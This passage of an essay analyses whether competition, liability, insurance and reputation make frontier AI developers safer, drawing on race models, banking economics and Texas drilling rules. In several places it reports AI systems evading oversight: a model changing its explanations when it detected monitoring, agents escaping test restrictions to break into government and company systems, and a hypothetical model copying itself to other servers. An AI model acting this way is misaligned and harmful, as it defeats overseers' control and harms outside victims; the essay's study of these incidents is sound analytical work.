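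The model has only two firms, and their spending does not speed up safety research. If AI is already well past the safety threshold, the leader keeps racing even under the strategy that would otherwise produce restraint, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while facing too much danger.

### How much of the haste comes from the contest

Unlike either of these models, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives dates and probabilities for the race, in a scenario where AI increasingly does its own research. The scenario starts when a model can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and its findings lower the danger at every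 later stage. A catastrophe at one developer wipes out all three.

Gan asks how much danger an extra month must remove before a developer will accept the delay. He calls this the hurdle, and for N developers it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. A developer counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds, which is a third of the total with three developers, so the hurdle from impatience alone is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 percent. The prize for commercial leadership is a share π of the industry's future value, and Gan sets π at one half. κ measures how much arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning the prize. Gan sets κ at 0.075, which means a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The contest therefore adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5 percentage points, for a total hurdle of about 8.3 percent. A rule that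 set one pace for all three developers would have a hurdle of 0.25 percent, because the industry bears all of the danger and someone wins the prize whatever the pace.

Racing developers use half their computing power for research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, they would take 30 months and the chance would still be 47 percent.

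How much of the difference the contest explains depends on which cause is removed first. If arriving early no longer improves any developer's odds, but each developer still ignores most of the danger it creates for the others, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, about nine-tenths of the way to its level under the common rule. If each developer is instead first made to count all of the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only the remaining 27 points. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every reason for speed, including the prize.

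| Assumed chance of catastrophe when racing | Contest's share if it goes first | Contest's share if it goes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

These figures depend heavily on assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which based them on judgment. He also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing on research, and chooses κ to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for developers to move that fast despite that much danger. It can't be evidence that the contest is strong, because nobody has measured how much a month's lead is worth in this market. If the scenario lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, no value of κ produces the assumed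 pace. Surveys that Gan cites put AI researchers' median estimate of that chance between 5 and 10 percent, but they don't assume development at full speed, and an estimate that did would presumably be higher.

In Gan's model, halving the prize's share of the industry's value while keeping κ fixed leads racing developers to cut research from 50 to 8 percent of their computing, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. Multiplying all the stakes by the same number would change nothing, as in the example with two developers. Adding developers also raises the chance of catastrophe, from 53 percent with two to 81 percent with four or five.

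Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about what one firm can do. If one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut the share of their computing spent on research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the industry gets 27 percent of the safety that the rule would bring. With a smaller prize, or more developers, the rivals might respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up. Audits have a limited effect for a similar reason. Making every developer spend 25 percent of its computing on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 54 percent, because developers use part of the extra safety to go faster. Gan expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, will not slow developers at all.

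### Publishing every finding

Gan also finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace without a speed limit if each one published its capability findings immediately. They would all then work from the same level of capability, so none could get ahead, and each developer's research would bring everyone's arrival forward by the same amount. Each developer would weigh the full shared danger against its own gain from arriving sooner, the same trade-off on which a common rule is based.

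This contradicts the franchise-value argument, which implies that if rivals can copy everything a developer learns, its rents should shrink, leaving it less reason to be careful. In Gan's model, publication doesn't remove the prize, which a developer still wins by lottery. Developers in the model also can't save money by testing less, as real developers could.

The result also requires complete and immediate publication. A developer that delays publication by a few months gets a head start, and any research it keeps private gives it a reason to speed up again. The model also leaves out the possibility that foreign developers could use the findings.

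### Whether developers are in this kind of race

People usually describe the trap as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes this. It argues that nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence, while a side that builds it either wins the race or loses control of the system, which would be a disaster for everyone. When the chance of disaster is high enough, building it alone is worse than not building it. If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side holds back if it trusts the other to do the same and races otherwise.

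*Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. It argues that racing isn't in a competitor's own interest because it makes disaster more likely, may bring less than its supporters expect, and makes opponents more likely to race too. Grace (2023) adds that AI differs from an arms race in how much one side's safety work benefits everyone.

Fudenberg and Koh's middle range has this structure, so the critics are right that restraint can be rational. For companies, though, the range may be narrow. In the example with two developers, hurrying is the better choice whatever the rival does if it adds less than 11.8 percent to the risk, and it is never the better choice above 13.3 percent. The game is a stag hunt only between those figures. The essay gets a much wider range by counting the disaster as far worse than gaining nothing. A company's accounts can't reflect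 that difference, because the worst outcome for its shareholders is losing everything. Pausing also costs a company money if it has large computing bills.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a stronger reply. It argues that a catastrophe would harm every competitor equally, whoever deployed first, so the prospect of a worse one doesn't deter anyone from deploying early. Greater danger may even make people invest less in protecting the future, because they expect it to be shorter. The point about deterrence holds only for danger that will exist whatever a developer does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race stops if a developer's own haste adds enough danger. RAND, a research organisation, has also modelled the choice and expects incentives to keep favouring acceleration, but its model is about nations, which have military reasons to want to be first.

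The disagreement then depends on what the people in charge believe and want. The essay reports that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10 percent or more, and takes this as a sign that cooperation is possible. One reader replied that an executive may see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely, and for that person the prize would be as large as the loss. The author conceded that this might well be true of the heads of AI companies. The quoted probabilities also describe the total danger, whereas an executive deciding whether to hurry needs to know how much of it the company could avoid by slowing down. Someone who thinks doom is 20 percent likely, but that a rival would create most of that risk anyway, still has a reason to race.

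## The view that competition makes developers more careful

A third view is that a developer's main reason to be careful is that customers will leave if its model proves dangerous, and that these customers have more power when they have more developers to choose from. None of the race models includes such customers. Economists of banking make a related argument, that competition makes banks safer by changing how their borrowers behave.

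### Why expensive loans can be riskier loans

In Hellmann and colleagues' model, banks compete for depositors and then choose between two assets whose returns they can't affect. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, argued that such models are fragile because they leave out incentives that work in the opposite direction. Banks also compete for borrowers, and borrowers decide how much risk to take. Borrowers can't repay if their projects fail, so they pay the extra interest from a higher rate less often on riskier projects. A higher rate therefore makes risky projects relatively more attractive.

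Suppose someone borrows $100 and can choose between two projects. One has a 95 percent chance of returning $130, and the other has an 80 percent chance of returning $134. Either returns nothing if it fails. At 6 percent interest, the borrower expects 0.95 × (130 − 106) = $22.80 from the safer project and 0.8 × (134 − 106) = $22.40 from the riskier one. At 12 percent, the figures are $17.10 and $17.60, so the borrower switches to the riskier project.

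A bank with few rivals may charge 12 percent interest even though its borrowers are more likely to default than at 6 percent. If it pays insured depositors 2 percent, and its loans all succeed or fail together, its expected profit on each $100 loan is 0.8 × 10 = $8 at the higher rate, compared with 0.95 × 4 = $3.80 at the lower one. The higher rate also raises the bank's chance of failure from 5 to 20 percent. A rival that offered loans at 6 percent would take away its borrowers and make them less likely to default.

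De Nicolo and Boyd (2003), in *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited*, complained that the older theory had made regulators suspicious of competition and had encouraged mergers as a response to instability. Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal (2006), in *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, reported that banks in more concentrated markets were closer to failure. They also showed that the older theory is sensitive to its assumptions. When they let banks hold safe bonds, a model based on charter value predicted that more competition would reduce risk, provided that the banks settled on the equilibrium they all preferred.

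### When margins become too thin

Lower interest rates also reduce what a bank earns from the borrowers who do repay. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, pointed out that the argument about borrowers ignores this lost income. Usually some borrowers default while others pay, and the interest from those who pay covers the losses from defaults. The lost income would make no difference if all loans failed together, because then nobody would pay interest.

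Suppose a bank with no capital pays depositors 2 percent and recovers nothing from a borrower who defaults. The table shows, for each of three loan rates, the largest share of loans that can default without the bank failing and an invented share that default in a bad year. Borrowers default less often at lower rates because they choose safer projects.

| Loan rate | Defaults the bank can survive | Defaults in a bad year |
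|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8.9% | 10% |
| 8% | 5.6% | 5% |
| 4% | 1.9% | 3% |

The bank survives a bad year only at the middle rate. Some competition makes it safer, but more competition shrinks its cushion against losses faster than it improves its loans. Martinez-Miera and Repullo find that this U-shaped pattern is general, with the risk of failure able to fall at first and then rise as the number of banks grows.

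*Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* describes a model in which banks with thinner margins choose safer loans because they are closer to failure. Competition still makes them more likely to fail, because the thinner margins add more risk than the safer loans remove. So even if competition makes a firm more cautious, the firm may not be safer.

### Whether AI has anything like a borrower

The argument applies to AI developers only if they charge someone who takes more risk when prices rise and whose failure can ruin the developer. Business customers are the obvious candidates. A company that builds a medical service on a model decides how carefully to check the model's answers, and a higher price per use might lead it to skip a second run that checks the first.

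But most customers pay for access whether or not their projects succeed. If the borrower in the example had to pay the $6 or $12 in advance out of savings, the charge would reduce the expected return from both projects by the same amount and wouldn't affect the choice between them. One customer's failure also rarely threatens a developer the way a large default threatens a bank.

The developer itself is a closer match for the borrower. It owes fixed payments for chips and data centres, about $895 billion in Anthropic's case, and its shareholders have limited liability. They bear the cost of a larger bill only if the company survives, so a larger bill makes a gamble more attractive to them, as a higher interest rate did to the borrower. Applied this way, the argument favours more competition among the lenders and computing companies that developers depend on. It gives no reason to want more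 developers, who might even bid up the price of chips and raise one another's bills.

### Customers who pay for safer models

A more direct argument is that customers will pay extra for a model that causes them less trouble. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) analyses a single developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give travellers bad legal advice. The resulting fines or reputational damage fall on the agencies, not directly on the developer. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency can add its own training before they all compete for travellers.

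An agency's cost per sale is

a + b/N^β,

where *N* is the amount of safety data used to train its chatbot. The cost with perfect training would be *a*. With only the baseline training, for which *N* is 1, accidents add *b*. The larger β is, the faster additional data reduces that part of the cost.

Each agency pays for its own accidents, so an agency can lower its costs by being careful and take sales from the others. As a result, each agency spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. Among Hellmann's banks, by contrast, those that gambled took customers from careful rivals.

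More agencies don't always bring more safety. Suppose that β is 1, that the agencies' services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and that the agencies do at least some of the training themselves. According to the formulas, *N* is then 15 percent above the level that would maximise combined profit with two agencies, and 53 percent above that level with five. But *N* is 17 percent lower with five agencies than with two, because each has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training. With enough agencies, total safety rises again, because the developer's training serves all of them at once and it becomes worthwhile for the developer to do more.

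The developer may still do too little. Suppose another $1 million of training would save the agencies $1.5 million in total. If the developer can collect only half of that saving through higher fees, it would lose $250,000 by doing the training, so it doesn't do it. The agencies would be better off paying for the training together, but each negotiates its own fee.

The competition described so far is among the developer's customers. In an appendix, Tsoy sketches a case with several developers. Customers could threaten to switch developers, which would lower their fees, but developers would spend as much on safety as before because a rival offer doesn't change how much more a customer will pay for a safer model. Switching has to remain somewhat difficult, since otherwise price competition would eliminate developers' profit from serving customers and drive them out of the market.

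The paper therefore doesn't support the claim that rivalry makes developers safer. Lower fees leave safety unchanged in its model, but that doesn't refute the franchise-value argument. Tsoy considers common, limited errors and excludes catastrophic risks, so no accident in the model can cost a developer its future profits.

### The race to the top

Anthropic uses the phrase "race to the top" for competition that leads developers to improve safety. One company adopts a safety practice, outsiders come to expect it, and competitors adopt it too so that they don't look worse. This requires someone to reward the first company, whether customers who pay more, staff who prefer to work there or officials who trust it. Otherwise, the company bears a cost that its rivals avoid.

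The reward also has to last long enough to make introducing the practice worthwhile. A developer gains little if competitors can copy the practice in a week, but the practice won't spread if they can't copy it at all. Competitors will also be most eager to copy what outsiders can see. Outsiders can easily compare companies' published safety policies, but not how carefully staff investigate a strange test result.

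A bad accident could also cost a developer more when it has rivals. The firm in the earlier example gambled for a gain of $4 billion. An accident would have cost it only 20 percent of its $100 billion franchise, perhaps because its customers had nowhere else to go. In the table below, rivals reduce the value of the franchise but increase the share of it that the firm would lose in an accident. The risk still has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident, and *d* is still 0.9.

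| Rivals | Franchise value | Share lost in an accident | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | 20% | $1.8 billion |
| A few | $60 billion | 80% | $4.3 billion |
| Many | $40 billion | 100% | $3.6 billion |

The firm is careful only when it has a few rivals, because only then does the expected loss exceed the $4 billion gain. These shares are invented, but they show where this view and the franchise-value view disagree. Competition makes the firm more careful if it increases the share at risk proportionally more than it reduces the franchise. If all customers would already leave after an accident, further competition can only make the firm less careful.

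### The case against a few dominant developers

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) accepts part of this argument. It notes that a company able to keep out all future competitors would probably have weaker market incentives to develop AI responsibly, though it would still have some. But it mainly concludes that competition can make AI companies spend less on safety, because speed is worth more to a company with rivals. It also cites research on long-running technology races in which a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. A dominant developer would therefore face less pressure from customers to act responsibly and have less reason to rush.

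Some advocates of open research object to concentration because it limits outside scrutiny. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that "safety is error correction", and that medicine and aviation improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. When only a few private companies have the most capable models, most researchers can't look for flaws in them. Konwinski proposes a research commons, well funded with public and philanthropic money, where outside scientists could work on such models. This is an argument for wider access rather than more commercial competition, since a single developer could in principle open its models to outside researchers, while competing developers could all refuse to.

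A dominant developer's mistakes might also affect more people at once. If everyone uses one model with a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw, there is a 5 percent chance that every customer is affected. If five developers each serve a fifth of the market and face the same chance independently, the expected number of affected customers is the same, and a failure that affects everyone is extremely unlikely, but the chance that at least one model is flawed rises to about 23 percent. Dividing the market is therefore safer if the harm stays with the flawed model's customers, but much more dangerous if a single flawed model is enough to cause a catastrophe for everyone.

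Critics of concentration also suspect that large developers want safety rules partly to protect their profits. Max von Thun, director of the Open Markets Institute Europe, a group that campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting them form a "safety cartel" in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks that many of their worries about safety are genuine, but also that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have few lasting advantages over cheaper rivals. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American developers are calling for a slower pace just as Chinese open-weight models undercut them on price. (Customers can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers.)

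A proposed rule can be good even if its supporters have a commercial motive. A required safety test might make carelessness less profitable and also keep out a small competitor that can't afford it. People who hold the franchise-value view might welcome both effects, but the critics consider the second harmful because customers would have fewer alternatives. Von Thun prefers rules written by public authorities, such as the European Union's AI Act, together with measures that make it easier for customers to switch between systems.

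### Whether buyers can discipline developers

Askell and colleagues describe the conditions under which market pressure makes products safe. The company has to know how safe its product is, and buyers have to be able to tell, either before or after they buy it. Buyers also need an alternative, and the harm has to fall on them rather than on others.

Customers can judge some kinds of AI safety fairly well. A travel agency soon finds out if its chatbot gives bad advice. Rare and severe dangers are much harder to see. Askell and colleagues expected that even the companies would struggle to measure the risks of complex models. They also expected that buyers who waited for failures to reveal those risks would be exposed to any irreversible ones. They added that market feedback might do little to encourage safe development if a new system were far ahead of everything before it.

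Safety is still hard to measure in 2026. OpenAI reported that the share of misaligned outcomes on one of its internal computer-use tests fell from 18.8 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 percent with its successor, GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware. But OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor. In tests of whether it could evade oversight, Astra began to detect that it was being observed and changed its explanations. Buyers who rely on a company's own results may therefore be comparing how models behave in tests rather than in use.

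Publicity can help where buyers can't see a problem for themselves. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could have silently worsened a model's answers when users seemed to be training competing systems with it. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. The criticism worked only because people had learned of a practice that an ordinary user might never have noticed.

Customers have alternatives. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones in September 2026. But von Thun worries that businesses could become tied to one supplier if they build its AI agents into their daily work. Customers' ability to leave also encourages safety only if they leave for something safer. Some may prefer a cheaper model with weaker safeguards, and others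 look for "abliterated" versions of open-weight models, which have been modified so that they no longer tend to refuse harmful requests. A developer that competes for those customers has a reason to be less careful.

The condition that the harm falls on the developer's customers fails most clearly for the gravest dangers. Tom's Hardware reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models evaded the restrictions of an internal evaluation and broke into systems belonging to the Australian and Canadian governments and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Buying a safer model from another developer would not have protected any of these victims. Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing this kind of harm, because the victims can't punish the developer by switching to a competitor.

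## The view that developers bear too little of the harm

Victims who can't punish a developer by switching to a competitor can still sue it. If courts made developers pay for all the harm they caused, including harm to outsiders, the number of competitors would matter much less. On the fourth view, this can't work for the largest harms, because a firm can't pay more than it has, so developers would be too careless whether they had many competitors or none.

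### Harm that exceeds what a firm has

A firm is *judgment-proof* if its assets can't cover the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this affects behaviour. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident with a $100,000 liability exactly like one with a $30,000 liability, since either would take everything they have. Shavell's corporate example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets and plans for a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant even if it isn't worth the danger, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

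Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could cause an accident that does $10 trillion of harm. A precaution that makes the accident one percentage point less likely saves society $100 billion on average. It saves the developer at most $10 billion, so the developer will refuse to pay more than that for it. The developer counts at most a tenth of the harm. (A liability cap below $1 trillion would reduce that fraction further.)

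The $1 trillion is the value of the whole company, so it already includes the franchise value. For the developer to count all of the harm, its owners would have to expect future profits worth $10 trillion today, or $1 trillion every year at the discount factor of 0.9 used in the earlier examples. Shielding the developer from competition would raise the fraction of the harm it counts, and competition that halved its value would cut that fraction to a twentieth, but no plausible change in the market would make it count all of the harm.

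Shavell's model also shows how much danger remains. Let x be the amount a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, h the harm and y what the firm has to lose. The best amount for society minimises x + p(x)h, while a firm that cares only about its average profit minimises x + p(x)y. Suppose the chance of an accident starts at 10 percent and every $5 billion spent on safety halves it. The best amount for society is then about $36 billion, which leaves a 0.07 percent chance of an accident. The developer stops at about $19 billion, slightly more than half that amount, which leaves a 0.72 percent chance, ten times as high. A firm with less than about $72 billion to lose would spend nothing on safety.

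This example assumes *strict liability*, under which a firm pays whenever it causes an accident. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell finds that this gives firms a stronger incentive, because a firm that meets the standard escapes liability entirely. If the law required $36 billion of safety spending, a developer with about $3.7 trillion to lose would comply, even though the harm is much larger than that. The $1 trillion developer still wouldn't, because spending $19 billion and accepting an expected liability of about $7 billion would cost it less. A court would also have to decide what counts as proper care for a new kind of model, perhaps years after the developer made its choices.

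A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the developer insured itself for the full $10 trillion, nine-tenths of its premium would pay for losses it could otherwise leave to the victims. Governments can require firms to carry insurance or to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful when insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful when insurers can't. Either requirement may also shut out firms that have few assets but would do more good than harm, which in AI could leave the market to a handful of large developers.

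### Which accidents competition prevents

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks how far these ideas apply to frontier developers. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI products, which did not fund the research.) Trout sorts accidents by whether they hurt customers or outsiders, and by whether they are small and frequent or rare and very large.

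Trout expects competition to make developers prevent the frequent accidents that cost customers money. For instance, models sometimes present invented claims as fact, which makes companies reluctant to use them for important work. A developer that solved this problem would win a lot of business. Tsoy's travel agency model, which excludes catastrophes, covers the same kind of accident.

Rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders are at the other extreme. Preventing them doesn't make the product noticeably better, and a start-up that has promised investors rapid growth may not want to spend money preventing something that might never happen. Trout's example is a model that copies itself to other servers while still in testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

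Trout argues that safety research is neglected, citing a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts said it should have a higher priority. When the survey's examples of such research included work on biased AI decisions, about as many respondents wanted more of it, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout takes this to mean that research on catastrophes is especially neglected. The survey is only weak evidence of neglect because it measured opinions rather than spending.

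Trout doesn't think judgment-proofness is the main cause. He tests whether each company could pay a liability of $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge in 2025, since most of their value lay in software and staff, which creditors can't easily sell. Trout gives more weight to the race for market share, safety research that rivals can copy, overconfident founders, and the industry's shared reputation, which one careless developer could ruin.

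That conclusion depends heavily on the $20 billion figure. Trout chose it because it is about the most that a company can insure commercially, not because a catastrophe would cost that much. Anthropic now passes the test, since its cash and short-term investments are several times that amount. But no developer could pay for an accident that did $10 trillion of harm, which is 500 times as much. Trout also guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. That is probably right, but both sums are small compared with what these companies hope to earn, so the guess is little guide to how they would respond to a liability in the trillions.

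Trout still favours compulsory insurance for catastrophes, because it could help with the other causes. An insurer has no stake in which of its customers wins the race, so it could insist on precautions that no developer would take alone and pay for safety research that benefits all of them. Trout prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, but accepts that insurance can do little about judgment-proofness at the largest developers and that nobody can commercially insure against human extinction.

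### What happened when Texas drillers had to buy insurance

Economists have better evidence about judgment-proof firms from oil and gas, where the largest environmental bill comes after the income has stopped. The owner of an exhausted well has to plug it so that it doesn't leak methane or contaminate groundwater. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the usual cost at $20,000 to $180,000 per well. A small company can avoid the bill by going bankrupt first. The United States has about 2.1 million unplugged abandoned wells.

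In 2001, Texas passed a law that required drillers to buy private insurance, in the form of bonds, against damage that exceeded their own assets. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, insurers based premiums on a company's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. A company with little money and a bad record therefore had to pay for a risk that others had previously borne.

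Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the rule's staggered introduction to measure its effects. From March 2002, each company had to comply when its licence next came up for renewal. Boomhower explains in the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* that companies couldn't manipulate this date. Differences between companies that had to comply early and those that had to comply late are therefore unlikely to reflect the companies' own choices.

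Small firms lost most from the rule. They produced less, and larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the production they gave up. Some production stopped altogether, mainly where costs were high and the harm to others may have exceeded the value of the oil and gas. Small firms' environmental records also improved substantially. These results would follow from Shavell's argument if the chance to escape liability through bankruptcy had been keeping careless firms in business.

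The Texas results are good evidence that judgment-proofness changes what firms do, but they don't show that larger AI developers would be safe. A large oil company can pay to plug its wells, but even a large AI developer's assets may be small compared with the harm it could cause. Moving business from small developers to large ones would help with accidents that would bankrupt Mistral but that Google could pay for. It would do much less about the catastrophes that most worry supporters of this view.

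Regulators have also struggled to set bonds high enough, even for a cost as easy to measure as plugging a well. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* compared bonds with costs in 13 states and found that in 11, the required bond would not cover the average cost of plugging a well whose owner had disappeared. An insurer of AI catastrophes would have to set its premium without a comparable record of past accidents.

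Firms can also move a liability to someone who is less able to pay. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that American wells change hands often, and that low-earning wells are especially likely to go to companies with lower revenues. The wells produce similar amounts afterwards, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. A rich AI developer might similarly put its most dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law made the parent company responsible.

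### Whether reputation covers the difference

Companies can lose more from an accident than courts make them pay, because people may stop doing business with them or demand better terms. Financial economists estimate this *reputational penalty* by measuring how much a company's market value falls when news of the accident comes out, then subtracting fines, damages and other legal costs. If the company's value falls by $100 million and legal costs explain $95 million of that, the reputational penalty is about $5 million.

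Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied 478 violations of environmental law between 1980 and 2000. They measured each company's share returns over two days around the first press report, according to Mirova's summary of the study, which has the same title. The companies lost about as much in market value as they did in legal penalties. In other words, investors expected them to pay the fine and then carry on much as before.

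Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result. In more recent data, they found smaller falls in market value and still no significant reputational penalty on average. That leaves the law to deter violations, which it may not do very reliably. Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, could explain very little of why some companies paid more than others.

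Financial misreporting, by contrast, carries a large reputational penalty. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers 585 companies that American securities regulators accused of misreporting between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, but the reputational penalty was over 7.5 times all legal and regulatory penalties combined. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar when the misreporting was revealed, plus another $3.08 on average.

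The obvious explanation is that a company has to keep doing business with the people it misled. Lenders can charge it more interest, and suppliers can ask for payment in advance. People who live beside a polluted river usually have no such power. If this is right, market penalties are much smaller for harm to outsiders than for harm to investors and trading partners, and customers' freedom to leave would do little to prevent AI accidents that hurt outsiders.

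But these cases differ in more than who was harmed. False accounts are evidence that managers lie, while a leak may be bad luck, so the market may be punishing dishonesty rather than harm to people the company depends on. Mirova also notes that the environmental study had documented fines for only 148 of its 478 violations. Neither study shows how customers would react to a catastrophe. An AI developer's customers might be alarmed by a failure that harmed only outsiders, because they run the same models in their own businesses, while oil buyers have no similar reason to worry about a leaking well.

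### What the breaches of July 2026 cost

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 should have had no internet access. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that the test involved more than 1,200 agents and that OpenAI lost control of several versions for weeks. The company admitted responsibility on July 21.

Researchers at Anthropic at first took the breach as proof that their own approach was safer. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its test agents had attacked outside companies too, including a cybersecurity firm. Anthropic and Irregular, a start-up helping with the tests, had left an internet connection open by mistake. In September, Anthropic disclosed another case of a Claude model getting into an outside system without permission.

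OpenAI's revenue reached a record in the quarter that included the July breach. Anthropic took in more than three times as much that quarter as in all of 2025. In November, months after its breaches became public, investors valued it at about $2 trillion.

These figures rule out a collapse in business, but they don't show that the breaches cost nothing. Demand for AI was growing so quickly that sales could have risen at either company even if important customers had left and other businesses had chosen another supplier or postponed contracts. OpenAI's large loss for the quarter doesn't show that the breach was expensive either, since the company was already spending heavily on computing.

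Share prices can't settle the question either, because neither company was publicly traded in July. Nobody can measure a two-day fall in value as Karpoff and colleagues did. Anthropic's valuation in November reflected everything investors then knew, including its rapid growth, and some investors may have seen the breaches as evidence of how capable its models were. Even if one of the companies had delayed its listing, the reason would have been uncertain, since some sceptics thought both had financial reasons to wait, according to Hindustan Times.

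OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the main rivals for business customers, disclosed breaches within weeks of each other, so a worried customer could not avoid the problem by switching from one to the other. This makes the effect of the breaches harder to see than if customers had moved to a developer that hadn't suffered one. If customers believe that every leading developer has the same weakness, none of those developers has much reason to fear losing them over a breach.

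Courts and governments might still impose larger costs. The accusation in the advocacy groups' lawsuit against Anthropic and other developers is broader than the July breaches would support, so the breaches alone don't explain the suit. Official inquiries and lawsuits often take years to produce a penalty, and in December 2026 it was too early to know the full legal cost. In September, President Trump defended his administration's light regulation and suggested that some people calling for guardrails had other motives. Altman and Amodei promised to give outside evaluators early access to their systems and agreed that development should slow down. A slowdown might cost the companies more than any fine.

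The evidence so far fits the claim that developers lose little business when they harm outsiders, but it is far from proving it. It also doesn't directly test Shavell's argument, because both companies could probably have paid for the damage. The breaches are better evidence that a developer may never be held liable for an accident it causes, a possibility that Shavell's model leaves out. In September, a group of researchers said it had found evidence that OpenAI agents were behind a cyberattack on a popular software service in May. If it takes outsiders four months to connect an attack to a developer, other attacks may go untraced. A developer that expects to be held liable for only half of its accidents will take only half of the harm into account, however rich it is.

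### Whether the firm's own destruction is enough of a threat

A natural objection is that a catastrophe would ruin the developer too. Its customers would leave or governments would close it, and in the worst case its executives would die along with everyone else. Trout describes work by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which the threat of losing franchise value can make a firm more careful than Shavell's model predicts, and sometimes more careful than is best for society.

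The example of the $1 trillion developer already includes the loss of the company, and the other $9 trillion of harm still doesn't affect its decision. Suppose an early release would earn the developer $3 billion and add a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster that destroys the company and does $10 trillion of harm to other people. The company's expected loss from the disaster is $1 billion, so it goes ahead even though it may not survive, while the expected loss to other people is $10 billion.

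Destroying a company also doesn't compensate its victims, because its value as a going business disappears with it. Anthropic's $2 trillion valuation might help deter it from taking a risk, but after a disaster the victims would have to share its remaining cash and equipment with its other creditors.

A firm can also rush because it wants to survive. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a firm that is more likely to fail from poor profits than from an accident takes even less care than an ordinary judgment-proof firm, because spending on safety makes bankruptcy more likely. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in this position. Suppose an extra month of testing would make a disaster 0.1 percentage points less likely but make it 0.5 points more likely that a rival drives the developer out of business. A developer that wanted only to survive would skip the testing.

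The people who run these companies may care about more than their shares. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. His colleague Drake Thomas said he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a slightly better chance of survival, according to Hindustan Times. Someone who feels this way takes far more of the harm into account than a shareholder concerned only with money. But an executive who fears for their own life is considering only one of the lives at risk, and how much weight they give the others depends on how much they care about other people.

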